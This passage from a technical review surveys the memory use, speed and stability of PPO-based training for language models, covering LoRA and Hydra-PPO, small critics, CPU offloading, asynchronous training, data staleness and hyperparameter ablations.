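| Sharding of optimiser state | 14.4 | 15.6 | 0.1 | 15.9 |
| Sharding of optimiser state and gradients | 12.8 | 14.5 | 0.6 | 14.3 |
| Sharding of everything | 12.0 | 17.3 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Sharding of everything, with offloading to CPU memory | 9.8 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 11.7 |
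| All savings, including recomputed activations | 5.4 | 11.8 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

With all memory-saving methods on, live data never took more than 5.4 GB, but the software reserved 11.8 GB, more than half of which was fragmentation. Sharding the weights as well as the optimiser state and gradients reduced allocated memory by 0.8 GB but increased reserved memory by 2.8 GB, probably because collecting each layer's weights before use and freeing them afterwards adds many temporary blocks of different sizes. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect with Llama-2-7B in ColossalChat on larger GPUs, where sharding everything reduced allocated memory from 39.2 to 32.3 GB but increased reserved memory from 56.2 to 60.5 GB.

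To find the source of the fragments, the researchers trained the policy and critic on answers collected beforehand, without generating or scoring anything, and fragmentation was smaller. They then tried a PyTorch function that returns unused memory blocks to the driver. Calling it after generation and scoring worked almost as well as calling it after every phase, while calling it only after training did little. So most of the fragments came from generation and scoring, although memory use peaked during training.

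When emptying the pool helped, it reduced reserved memory by 25 per cent on average and made runs 2 per cent slower. It had no effect or slightly increased the peak when there was little fragmentation to begin with. It only partly solved the problem in the sharded Llama run, which still reserved 54.5 GB.

To lower peak memory, a technique also has to save memory in the phase where the peak occurs. For GPT-2 in ColossalChat, the peak came during generation and scoring, so recomputing activations during training left the peak unchanged at 22.9 GB.

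This waste comes from the software, not the PPO algorithm. ColossalChat's original generating function used so much memory that Zhou and colleagues replaced it before taking their measurements. They tested only two frameworks and a few fairly small models, and they did not test paged caches, which store keys and values in small, fixed-size blocks to avoid this kind of waste. A run with a high peak in reserved memory might still fit on a smaller GPU, because PyTorch tries to release unused blocks before it raises an out-of-memory error.

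### One base model for four roles

LoRA saves memory in PPO in two ways. The more obvious one is that only the added matrices, called an adapter, need gradients and optimiser state. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model computes with

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. With the rank $r$ set to 128, as Santacroce and colleagues had it, a square matrix of width 4,096 has 16.8 million frozen weights and about 1 million trained ones. Over all the linear layers of Llama 7B, the adapter comes to about 320 million parameters, or 5 per cent of the model.

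The other saving comes from switching the adapter off. LoRA never changes the original weights, so the policy without its adapter is exactly the reference model, and the critic without its adapter is the reward model it started from. Memory then holds two full models instead of four. Santacroce and colleagues report that this method saved about 20 per cent of memory and performed as well as ordinary LoRA.

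Their Hydra-PPO needs only one full model. During the SFT stage, they train one network with two output layers, one that predicts the next token and one that scores answers. The loss is the usual SFT loss plus the reward model's loss, which they typically multiply by 0.1. In the PPO stage, this network gets two adapters. It acts as the policy with one on, as the critic with the other on, and as the reference model and the reward model with both off. A variant, J-Hydra-PPO, uses one adapter for both the policy and the critic.

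The measurements are for Llama 7B on eight 80 GB GPUs, with texts of 800 tokens. Memory is in GB per GPU.

| Method | Answers per GPU at a time | Models | Activations | Total | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 | 101.3 | 220 | – |
| LoRA-PPO | 1 | 53.2 | 12.5 | 68.0 | 18.75 |
| J-Hydra-PPO | 4 | 14.3 | 51.4 | 67.9 | 5.01 |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 | 52.8 | 71.1 | 6.47 |

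The memory measured for the models is consistent with a 16-bit copy of Llama 7B taking about 13.5 GB, since LoRA-PPO holds four copies and Hydra-PPO holds one. Total memory use is similar because Hydra-PPO uses the saved memory for a larger batch. Activations take about 13 GB per answer with either method, so Hydra-PPO would need only around 30 GB with one answer at a time. The larger batch also made Hydra-PPO faster. Generation and scoring fell from 17.23 to 4.88 seconds per sample, while update time hardly changed.

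The LoRA measurement is another reason to doubt the activation memory estimated for full PPO. The estimate is eight times the measured figure for an answer of the same length, even though LoRA on every linear layer has to store most of the activations that full training stores.

Santacroce and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the methods' answers on four datasets. With Llama 7B, the average win rate was 55.5 per cent for Hydra-PPO, 50.7 for LoRA-PPO and 48.6 for SFT. With the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, LoRA-PPO beat Hydra-PPO by 56.6 to 52.3. The researchers suspect that a small model has too little capacity to both write answers and score them. Hydra-PPO also started from its own jointly trained base, so these scores don't isolate the effect of sharing a model between the two tasks. They did not run full PPO because it was too expensive, so the results don't show how much LoRA itself reduces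 quality.

With Llama, the single-adapter variant had an average win rate of 46.5 per cent, below the 48.5 per cent of the model it started from, and finding workable settings took several attempts. It used only 3.2 GB less memory per GPU than Hydra-PPO. The researchers speculate that combining the policy and critic made PPO's instability worse. Stiennon and colleagues had separated the two networks for a similar reason.

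Sharing one network between the policy and critic is much more attractive without LoRA. In their earlier analysis of training costs, Besta and colleagues note that sharing saves the most memory when the critic would otherwise be as large as the policy. For four 7-billion-parameter models, it would remove up to 126 of the 280 GB. But unlike changing where or when the models run, sharing changes how training updates the weights, so the memory saving doesn't show whether the policy will learn as well.

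Separate adapters on a common base have worked with larger models. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) describe PPO with 7- and 29-billion-parameter models in which only the SFT model was fully in GPU memory. The policy, critic and reward model were adapters with their own output layers. They also found no significant difference in quality between a reward model trained with LoRA and one trained in full. They show that the layout is practical at 29 billion parameters but give no memory measurements.

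### Smaller and frozen critics

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how small a critic can be by training Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. A single 0.6-billion-parameter critic helped an 8-billion-parameter policy improve, though less than a full-size critic did. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic failed and a 4-billion-parameter one worked. Liu and colleagues suggest that small critics predict outcomes badly because they are less familiar with the long solutions that larger policies write.

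Averaging the predictions of two small critics barely reduced the error at first. Both critics started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same answers, so their predictions were nearly identical. Liu and colleagues then gave each critic half of the answers to each prompt, so with 32 answers per prompt, each critic learns from 16. Both critics still train on every prompt, because if they learn from different prompts, their predictions can diverge so much that training collapses. With the answers split this way, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy, and adding more critics brought no comparable gain.

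PPO with two small critics reportedly had 20 per cent lower peak memory than PPO with a full-size critic, and its steps were about 20 seconds shorter. At 18 bytes per parameter, replacing a 14-billion-parameter critic with two of 1.7 billion reduces the memory for the policy and critics from 504 to 313 GB, or by 38 per cent. The measured peak plausibly fell by less because it also includes memory that doesn't depend on the critic, such as the policy's activations. The experiments used one model family, answers of at most about 8,000 tokens and few random seeds. The full method also changes the loss, for example by ignoring the advantages at the 20 per cent of tokens where the critics agree most, so its accuracy scores don't isolate the effect of using small critics.

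Li and colleagues froze the critic but kept it at full size. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, verifiable rewards and eight 80 GB GPUs, ordinary PPO peaked at 22.0 GB of allocated and 32.4 GB of reserved memory per GPU. Freezing the critic lowered these peaks to 18.9 and 23.0 GB. Reserved memory fell by 9.4 GB and allocated memory by only 3.1 GB, so most of the reduction was in memory that the software had reserved but was not using. The lower figures apply only once a good critic exists, and training this one took 800 steps of ordinary PPO at full memory use.

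*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) describes a critic that adds less than 0.5 per cent to the trained parameters and needs no second full set of optimiser state. By the usual count of parameters and optimiser state, this removes almost all of the memory a critic needs. But the experiment records did not include peak memory, and the paper does not claim a measured saving.

### Moving idle data to CPU memory

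Offloading moves data that a phase doesn't need from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory, called CPU memory or host memory. This can make a run possible on hardware that would otherwise have too little GPU memory. *RLLaVA* (2025), a framework for training models on text and images, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on counting and mathematics tasks with a single 24 GB GPU. It kept most of the training state in CPU memory during generation, and freed the generating software's GPU memory during training. Measured GPU memory use peaked at about 21 GB during generation and 21 to 22 GB during training, whereas the 18-byte count gives 72 GB for training a model of that size without offloading.

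Offloading is just as useful for very large models. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used PPO with a separate, full-size critic to train a 122-billion-parameter model on automatically checked command-line tasks. By the same count, the policy and critic together need about 4.4 TB of memory. The two networks took turns on the same GPUs, and the idle one had to be offloaded.

Offloading slows training. *Reg-DPO* (2025) reports this for a video model trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without reinforcement learning. Moving the model's frozen parts out of GPU memory after each use saved about 10 GB and added about a minute per batch. Besta and colleagues avoid offloading in *RPEG* because of this slowdown, but they assume a system with plenty of GPUs.

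CPU memory can run out as well. *RL in the Wild* (2025) measured training with verifiable rewards on two machines with eight GPUs each. A training run on mathematics failed at a batch size of 512 because the offloaded parameters, gradients and optimiser state had used up the CPU memory.

Yao and He (2026) give the most detailed account of this limit in *FlashNext-RL*. They trained a model with 125 billion parameters, plus a frozen table of another 51 billion, on software engineering tasks with verifiable rewards and no critic. The training machine had eight GPUs with 179 GiB each and about 1,937 GiB of available CPU memory. With Adam, the 32-bit weights, gradients and two running averages would have needed 1,922 GiB, and the frozen table another 95 GiB. Switching most of the weights to Muon, an optimiser that keeps only one running average, reduced the planned total to 1,537 GiB.

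Even then, the first version with fast copying ran out of memory, and the system killed it at 1,887 GiB. GPUs copy data fastest to and from pinned memory, which the operating system may not move. PyTorch's standard method rounds every pinned block up to a power of two and never returns it, which added 28 per cent here. The run fit in ordinary CPU memory, but each optimiser update took 66 seconds. Yao and He then reserved pinned regions of exactly the right size, which kept memory use close to that of the slow version and cut the update to 12.5 seconds.

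Adding up the CPU memory each process appeared to use gave 2,251 GiB, more than the machine had. Actual use was 1,578 GiB. The sum was too high because eight processes shared the frozen table and each one's total included all of it.

Copying gradients still slowed training because the software moved them to CPU memory after every small batch and waited for each copy to finish, leaving the GPUs only 7 to 8 per cent busy. Yao and He then let most of the gradients accumulate on the GPUs and moved them once per step. This raised peak allocated memory from 118.5 to 149.3 GiB per GPU but cut the time for a step from about 242 seconds to between 91 and 101. A full-size critic with the same optimiser would have needed roughly another 1,400 GiB of CPU memory, far more than this machine had left.

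## Measured training time and experiments that shorten it

Generation usually takes most of the time in a PPO step, although it needs only a small part of the computation. The benchmark in *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) used prompts and answers of 256 tokens each. Generation made up about 20 per cent of the computation, but it took most of the time in each step for a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs. For a 13-billion-parameter model, PPO took 10.8 hours, after 2.5 hours of SFT and a quarter of an hour of training a small reward model.

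### Why generation is slow

To produce each token, a GPU must read all of the policy's weights from memory. An NVIDIA A100 GPU can read about 2 TB per second, so a 7-billion-parameter model with 14 GB of weights needs at least 7 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic for that token would take about 0.05 milliseconds at the GPU's top speed. The model generates the tokens of an answer one at a time, so an answer of 1,024 tokens takes at least 7 seconds, and one of 32,768 tokens takes at least 3.8 minutes.

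Scoring the finished 1,024-token answer takes about 0.05 seconds because the hardware reads the model's weights once for all the tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed rather than memory. An update needs roughly three times as much arithmetic as scoring but still takes far less than a second for this answer.

Generating many answers together uses the GPU better because it can read the weights once to produce a token for each answer. Up to a point, generating 64 answers takes little longer than generating one. But the GPU must also read each answer's key-value cache at every token, so generation slows down as answers grow. In the older 7-billion-parameter model described earlier, the cache for a single answer reaches 17 GB at 32,768 tokens, which is more than the weights. In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured GPU utilisation below 40 per cent during generation on three types of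 GPU.

The share of time each stage takes depends heavily on the software. In *HybridFlow*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that generation took up to 81 per cent of a PPO step in NeMo-Aligner, an RLHF framework whose generation code had no key-value cache. In one example from their own system, generating answers and updating the policy together took 59 per cent. The critic, scoring and data movement took the rest.

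Two measurements from training with verifiable rewards suggest that generation also takes most of the training time when answers are long. In *AReaL*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on answers of up to 32,000 tokens, with separate GPUs for generating and updating. Training was faster with three-quarters of the GPUs on generation than with half. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on answers of up to 64,000 tokens, and each step took 1,240 seconds. A change to generation alone cut this to 601 seconds. If updates took as long as before, generation must have taken at least half of the original step.

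### Waiting for the longest answer

Suppose eight GPUs each generate eight answers at once, and 63 of the 64 answers finish in one minute while the last takes five. A synchronous system finishes the whole batch before it updates the policy, so seven GPUs sit idle for four of the five minutes, which wastes 28 of the 40 GPU-minutes. The eighth GPU uses little of its capacity during those four minutes because it is generating only one answer. In five minutes, the GPUs have room for 320 minutes of answer generation (64 answers for five minutes each), but the batch uses only 68, or 21 per cent.

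If scoring and updating take another minute, the step lasts six minutes instead of the two it would take without the long answer. Running more copies of the policy on more GPUs would only leave more GPUs idle, because the tokens of the long answer must still be generated one after another.

PPO's critic and clipping don't cause this waste. GRPO has the same problem if it waits for every answer, and reasoning tasks make it worse because their answers vary so much in length.

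### Placing the models and re-dividing the policy

PPO's four models can share all the GPUs and run one at a time, or each can have its own GPUs. Sharing keeps every GPU busy as long as there is enough work. With separate GPUs, the critic and the policy can update at the same time, but the other models' GPUs are idle while the policy generates.

Sheng and colleagues compared ways of placing PPO's four models on up to 128 A100 GPUs, using Llama models of equal size. On 16 to 64 GPUs, training was fastest when all four models shared the same GPUs. On larger clusters, dividing the same batch among so many GPUs left each with little to compute between exchanges of data, and putting models on separate GPUs started to be faster. For 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, the best layout gave 64 GPUs to the policy, 32 to the critic and 16 to each of the two frozen models.

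Policy updates also run well with the weights split into many parts, whereas generation runs better with fewer parts and more complete copies of the policy, each working on its own answers. On 16 GPUs, generating with a 7-billion-parameter policy split into two parts instead of eight took 60 per cent less time.

Switching between the two layouts means moving weights between GPUs at every step. Suppose four GPUs each hold a quarter of the 14 GB of weights for training, and generation needs two copies of the policy with half on each GPU. A simple system first collects the whole model on every GPU, so each one receives 10.5 GB. *HybridFlow* assigns each GPU a half that includes the quarter it already holds, so each receives only 3.5 GB. With 70-billion-parameter models, this reduced the switching time by as much as 78 seconds, or 89 per cent.

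Across all the PPO tests, HybridFlow processed on average 3.7 times as many tokens per second as DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.3 times as many as OpenRLHF, another open framework. All answers had exactly 1,024 tokens, so no time was lost waiting for longer ones. Sheng and colleagues measured only speed, but HybridFlow's changes do not alter PPO's calculations, so they should not affect what the model learns. The open-source version of HybridFlow, verl, is now commonly used for experiments with verifiable rewards.

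### Overlapping scoring and generation

OPPO, a system by Yan and colleagues, keeps PPO with a reward model but sends each answer to the reward model in chunks. The reward model processes one chunk while the policy writes the next, so only the last chunk remains when the answer ends. This doesn't change the score. Chunks of about 500 tokens worked best, since smaller ones made the GPUs switch tasks too often and larger ones left less work to overlap.

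OPPO also starts a few more answers than the batch needs. The update uses the first ones to finish, and the remaining answers continue in the next step. In the example of 64 answers, starting 65 would let the update begin after one minute.

Training a 7-billion-parameter policy to the same reward on Stack Exchange questions took 2,300 minutes with OPPO and 4,300 with TRL, a widely used training library. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, OPPO took 5,200 minutes and TRL took 13,000. Separate tests showed that most of the gain came from not waiting for long answers. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, overlapping scoring with generation made training 1.2 times as fast on its own, while carrying unfinished answers over to later steps made it 1.6 times as fast.

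Learning was not measurably worse. Reward rose at nearly the same rate per step, averaged over five runs, and the final models' average scores on five benchmarks were almost identical. Staleness was low because 78 per cent of answers finished in the step they started in, and another 20 per cent finished in the next.

### Cutting long answers into segments

In UloRL, Du and colleagues extend the idea of carrying answers over by limiting how many tokens the policy may add to an answer in one step. Finished answers go to training, and unfinished ones continue in the next step with the updated policy. In the example, one-minute segments would spread the long answer over five steps, and each step would take two minutes instead of six.

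With the 30-billion-parameter model and verifiable rewards, using two segments reduced the time per step from 1,240 to 774 seconds. Using four reduced it to 601 seconds, making each step 2.06 times as fast as the original. Overall training speeds up by the same factor only if each step still trains on as many finished answers and the model learns as much from them.

A long answer now contains text from several versions of the policy, so it is unclear which probabilities to use in PPO's ratio. Du and colleagues tried two methods. The first divides by the probability from whichever version wrote each segment, as PPO's theory requires. The second treats the whole answer as if the current policy had written it, which sets every ratio to 1 and disables the clip. The policy learned better with the second method, though it is less accurate, when answers could be up to 4,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens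 long. Du and colleagues suggest that clipping had made the policy's answers less varied, and that the last segment, which was on-policy, limited the harm from the older ones. They report that the second method matched training on uncut answers at 4,000 tokens, a much easier test than the 64,000 tokens used to measure speed.

### Fully asynchronous training

In AReaL, one group of GPUs generates answers continuously instead of in fixed steps, while another updates the policy whenever enough answers have arrived. When new weights are ready, the generating GPUs interrupt their unfinished answers, load the weights, recompute the key-value cache and continue writing. Interrupting answers increased generation throughput by 12 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with waiting for them to finish. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance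 Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each generating worker instead finishes its current small batch before loading new weights. This avoids recomputing the cache and mixing several versions of the policy in one answer.

Fu and colleagues trained models on mathematics and programming tasks with verifiable rewards, using 128 to 384 GPUs. The table compares AReaL with verl and with a synchronous version of AReaL. It reports accuracy on a mathematics competition for the two smaller models and on programming problems for the two larger ones.

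| Model size | Hours with verl | Hours with synchronous AReaL | Hours with AReaL | Accuracy, synchronous AReaL | Accuracy, AReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| 7 billion | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 14 billion | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 32 billion | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

AReaL's asynchronous training took 36 to 61 per cent as long as its synchronous version, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The headline speedup of 2.77 times is for the smallest model, compared with the synchronous version. Compared with verl, the speedup was 2.3 times for that model and 1.5 times for the largest. The hours for verl are estimates from its measured throughput.

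### What the speed-up figures compare

The published figures look like a ranking of systems, but they have different baselines and different workloads.

| Source | Rewards | Answer length | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | reward model | exactly 1,024 tokens | OpenRLHF | 3.3 on average |
| Sheng and colleagues | reward model | exactly 1,024 tokens | NeMo-Aligner | 12.5 on average, up to 20.6 |
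| Yan and colleagues | reward model | varied | TRL, Stack Exchange task | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| Du and colleagues | verifiable | up to 64,000 tokens | the same system without segments | 2.06 per step |
| Fu and colleagues | verifiable | up to 32,000 tokens | verl | 1.5 to 2.3 |

A measured speedup can depend more on the baseline than on the new method. Yan and colleagues found OPPO 4.5 times as fast as TRL on two machines, but only 1.1 times as fast as AReaL in a comparison with more advanced systems. In that comparison, a step took 99.8 seconds with OPPO, 109.9 with AReaL and 120.5 to 125.4 with verl. HybridFlow's largest gain was over NeMo-Aligner, the system without a key-value cache.

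In every case, the developers tested their own system, which they probably knew how to tune better than the alternatives. The results also depend on the hardware and the length of the answers. Fu and colleagues note that AReaL's advantage can shrink when answers are short, because the GPUs updating the model then can't keep up with generation. The figures are good evidence that particular set-ups wasted a lot of time, but multiplying them together would overstate the combined gain, since several of these methods remove the same waiting time.

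### How stale the data can get

A drawback of asynchronous training is that the policy learns from text generated by an older version of itself. Ordinary PPO already does this on a small scale when it makes several updates on one batch. With asynchronous generation, the version that generated the text can be many updates behind, and PPO's clipping then works badly. Suppose the older version gave a token a probability of 0.2, later updates have raised it to 0.3, and the token has a positive advantage. The ratio is already 1.5 before the next update begins, which is above the usual limit of 1.2, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient.

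Fu and colleagues used a modified objective that separates the two jobs of the old policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\big(u_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_t\big)\right],\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is the token's probability under the policy version that generated it, and $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is its probability under the policy just before the current training step. The clip limits movement away from this recent policy. The fraction in front corrects for using text generated by an older version. In the example, $u_t$ starts at 1, and the token has a weight of 1.5.

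To test the objective, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on staleness, counted in training steps. The scores are percentages on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Maximum staleness | Thousands of tokens trained on per second | Score with ordinary PPO objective | Score with modified objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 129 | 42.0 | – |
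| 1 | 269 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 357 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 357 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 372 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 382 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 397 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

A staleness of one or two steps provided most of the extra speed, and even ordinary PPO lost little accuracy at that level. At higher staleness the modified objective clearly helped, but it did not fully recover the lost accuracy at 16 steps or more. Ordinary PPO's very low score at a staleness limit of 4 does not fit this pattern and suggests that individual runs vary a lot. There is less evidence about asynchronous training with a reward model. Yan and colleagues found that with a staleness of 5, it learned more slowly per step and ended with a worse model.

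The number of steps does not fully measure staleness, because the learning rate determines how far the policy moves in each step. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, using plain GRPO with no further correction for stale data. They refreshed the generating copy of the policy every 8, 16 or 32 updates. All runs were stable when the refresh interval times the learning rate was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and all collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halved the highest stable learning rate.

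A lower learning rate could also merely postpone the collapse. When the generating copy was refreshed every 32 updates, training collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$, and reward could rise for much of that time. At $8 \times 10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter model was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to a refresh, so these timings are approximate. Most settings were run only once, although three runs at the longest refresh interval agreed with one another.

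The threshold does not carry over to every set-up. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. With a refresh every 64 updates, the interval times the learning rate was 40 times the level at which the Llama runs collapsed, but GRPO without correction ended at 74 to 78 per cent accuracy after 100 updates. With a refresh every 96 updates, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in all three runs. Weighting each token by the training policy's probability divided by the probability recorded during generation, capped at 2, kept accuracy at 76 to 79 per cent.

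Pan first reached a different conclusion because mistakes in the set-up made a new method look better than this correction. In one of two training programs, the first 33 updates all used the same batch, and the runs with the correction later fell to zero reward. They reached about 0.70 when every update used a new batch. Clipping also had no effect in the runs labelled as PPO with clipping, because the software calculated the old probabilities from the current policy just before each update, which made every ratio 1 no matter how old the text was. Small errors like these could affect other comparisons of methods for stale data, and they are hard to notice because the training logs look normal.

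Developers can also limit staleness by discarding stale answers. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that an answer grows stale both while the policy generates it and while it waits in a queue for training. Filtering out answers based on both delays gave better results on mathematics than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of its speed.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a project that used both synchronous and asynchronous training. For reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, the developers trained entirely on-policy. They shortened the wait for the last answers to finish by generating with 8-bit numbers, which halves the weight data to read compared with 16-bit numbers, and by having the model predict several tokens at a time.

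For programming and search tasks, where the model works through many steps with outside tools, the developers switched to asynchronous training without a critic. They send new weights to the generating GPUs after a fixed number of updates and reset the optimiser each time. The software records the exact tokens and their probabilities during generation, because keeping every old version of such a large model would be impractical. It then ignores any token whose probability has changed too much in either direction. It also discards a whole answer if the model version that began it is too far behind the current one. Long answers are the most likely to exceed that limit, so the rule probably shifts the training data towards shorter ones.

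## Ablations that change one setting at a time

The collapse threshold that Song and colleagues found for stale data depended on the combination of refresh interval and learning rate. PPO has about ten settings that can affect stability. To find out which matter, researchers run ablations, in which they change one part of a method, keep the rest fixed and compare the results.

### Early evidence from simulated robots

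PPO began as a simpler replacement for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which directly limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies but needs heavy computation at every step. PPO earned higher rewards, and most researchers credited its clipped objective. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noticed that the standard PPO implementation contained nine other changes that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, clipping the critic, scaling the initial weights layer by layer and sometimes lowering the learning rate over time. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without such changes, using at least 80 runs for each average reward in the table.

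| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The extras increased PPO's reward by 17 to 20 per cent. With the extras in both algorithms, TRPO came close to PPO on two tasks and beat it by 28 per cent on Humanoid. PPO with the extras but no clip scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues describe these scores as little different from normal PPO's. That is fair for Hopper and Humanoid, but the Walker2d score was 13 per cent lower, even though they had searched for the best combination of extras for the version without a clip.

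They also explain why the clip restrains the policy so loosely. The clip has no effect on the first update of each batch, so how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. In their runs, the largest probability ratios regularly exceeded the clip limit, and they suspect this makes PPO sensitive to the learning rate.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to test more than 50 choices. They varied related choices in groups, with the learning rate in every group, and judged each value by how well its better runs did. They avoided changing one choice at a time because some choices, such as the learning rate and the mini-batch size, have to be tuned together. Setting everything at random didn't work because one bad value was often enough to prevent learning.

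PPO's objective was the best or among the best on all five tasks. Clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 worked reasonably well everywhere, as did a $\lambda$ of 0.9. Clipping the critic reduced performance at every threshold, and normalising advantages made little difference. Normalising the critic's targets was crucial on two robots but clearly harmful on another. Smaller initial weights in the policy's last layer, a detail that papers rarely mention, had one of the largest effects, raising the Humanoid score by 66 per cent.

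These results don't transfer directly to language models. The robots' policies were small networks that started from random weights, whereas RLHF starts from a model that already writes well and could lose that ability. For example, penalties for drift rarely helped the robots but were essential in the best-known ablations on RLHF.

### How plain PPO collapsed on a 7-billion-parameter model

Zheng and colleagues ran those ablations with a reward model trained on human preferences. At each step, the policy wrote 128 answers, and PPO updated it on 32 at a time. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy and $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$ for the critic. Plain PPO ended in the collapse described earlier, which showed in answer length, perplexity and KL divergence but not in average reward. The distribution of rewards stayed the same during stable training but developed a long tail after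 the collapse. Zheng and colleagues argue that the highest score a good answer can reach varies by prompt, so the best version of the policy probably comes before the collapse and not at the highest average reward.

They then tested possible remedies:

- **Reward scaling.** Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, which had been so useful for robots, didn't prevent the collapse.
- **Reward normalisation and clipping.** Shifting rewards to mean zero, scaling them to variance one and cutting off values beyond 0.3 in either direction kept training stable for a while. But the warning metrics kept rising, which suggests that this only delayed the collapse. Looser limits gave higher rewards and more drift.
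- **Advantage clipping.** A tight limit on advantages had a similar effect to a tight limit on rewards. Combining changes to the advantages with clipping of the critic caused conflicts, so Zheng and colleagues advise against mixing these methods.
- **KL penalty.** A coefficient of 0.05 gave lasting stability. Lower coefficients led to higher rewards and more drift, in a regular order. Anthropic had earlier used 0.001 and seen little effect.
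- **Entropy bonus.** Rewarding the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens could also give lasting stability, but only with a carefully chosen limit on the bonus. Changing that limit by 10 per cent made training collapse.
- **Clip range and gradient clipping.** Different values made little difference, and PPO's clip did not stabilise training as the KL penalty did.

Training failed badly when the policy started from a pretrained model without SFT. The critic's starting point mattered much less, although training the critic before the policy made the early steps steadier.

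The resulting recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips rewards, adds the KL penalty, trains the critic first, and clips the gradients and the critic. It also mixes pre-training text into the updates, because PPO had lowered the model's scores on a Chinese knowledge test. PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that invited harmful answers, people preferred its answer 62 per cent of the time and the SFT model's 5 per cent, with the rest ties. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44 and 30 per cent. These comparisons show that the whole recipe works, but they don't measure how much each part adds to answer quality.

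The ablations mostly used a small part of the Chinese data, and Zheng and colleagues stopped runs once they had seen enough to compare them. This is reasonable for finding changes that fail quickly, but the runs that looked stable could have collapsed later.

### What each setting does

The table lists typical values from language-model runs. The last two columns combine observed failures with what the formulas imply. The evidence is strongest for the learning rate and the KL coefficient and weakest for value clipping.

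| Setting | Typical value | What it controls | If too low or too weak | If too high or too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | the size of each change to the weights | reward barely rises | KL divergence and gradient norm jump, and quality may never recover |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.05 with a reward model, often 0 with verifiable rewards | the cost of drifting from the reference model | the policy exploits the reward model, often with long, repetitive answers | the policy hardly changes and reward stays low |
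| Clip range $\varepsilon$ | 0.2, sometimes 0.28 for increases | how far a token's ratio can move before its gradient stops | learning is slow, especially for rare tokens | large updates get through, especially on stale text |
| GAE $\lambda$ | 0.9 to 1 | how much advantages depend on the critic | the critic's errors bias the advantages | advantages become noisy |
| Batch size | 128 to 2,048 answers | how many answers the policy writes per step | updates are noisy | early progress is slow unless the learning rate also rises |
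| Mini-batch size | 32 to 512 answers | how many answers each update uses | updates are noisy, and later ones use older text | each batch gives few updates |
| Updates per batch | 4 to 8 | how much the policy learns from the same text | slow generation yields little learning | ratios drift and many tokens hit the clip |
| Reward normalisation and clipping | mean 0, variance 1, with a limit on extreme values | the scale of rewards relative to the KL penalty | a few extreme scores dominate | good and excellent answers get the same reward |
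| Advantage normalisation | mean 0, variance 1 over the batch or group | the size of updates from batch to batch | the size of updates varies with the rewards | tiny differences in reward cause large updates |
| Value clipping | 0.2 | how far the critic's predictions move per step | an unusual batch can throw the critic off | the critic lags behind the policy |

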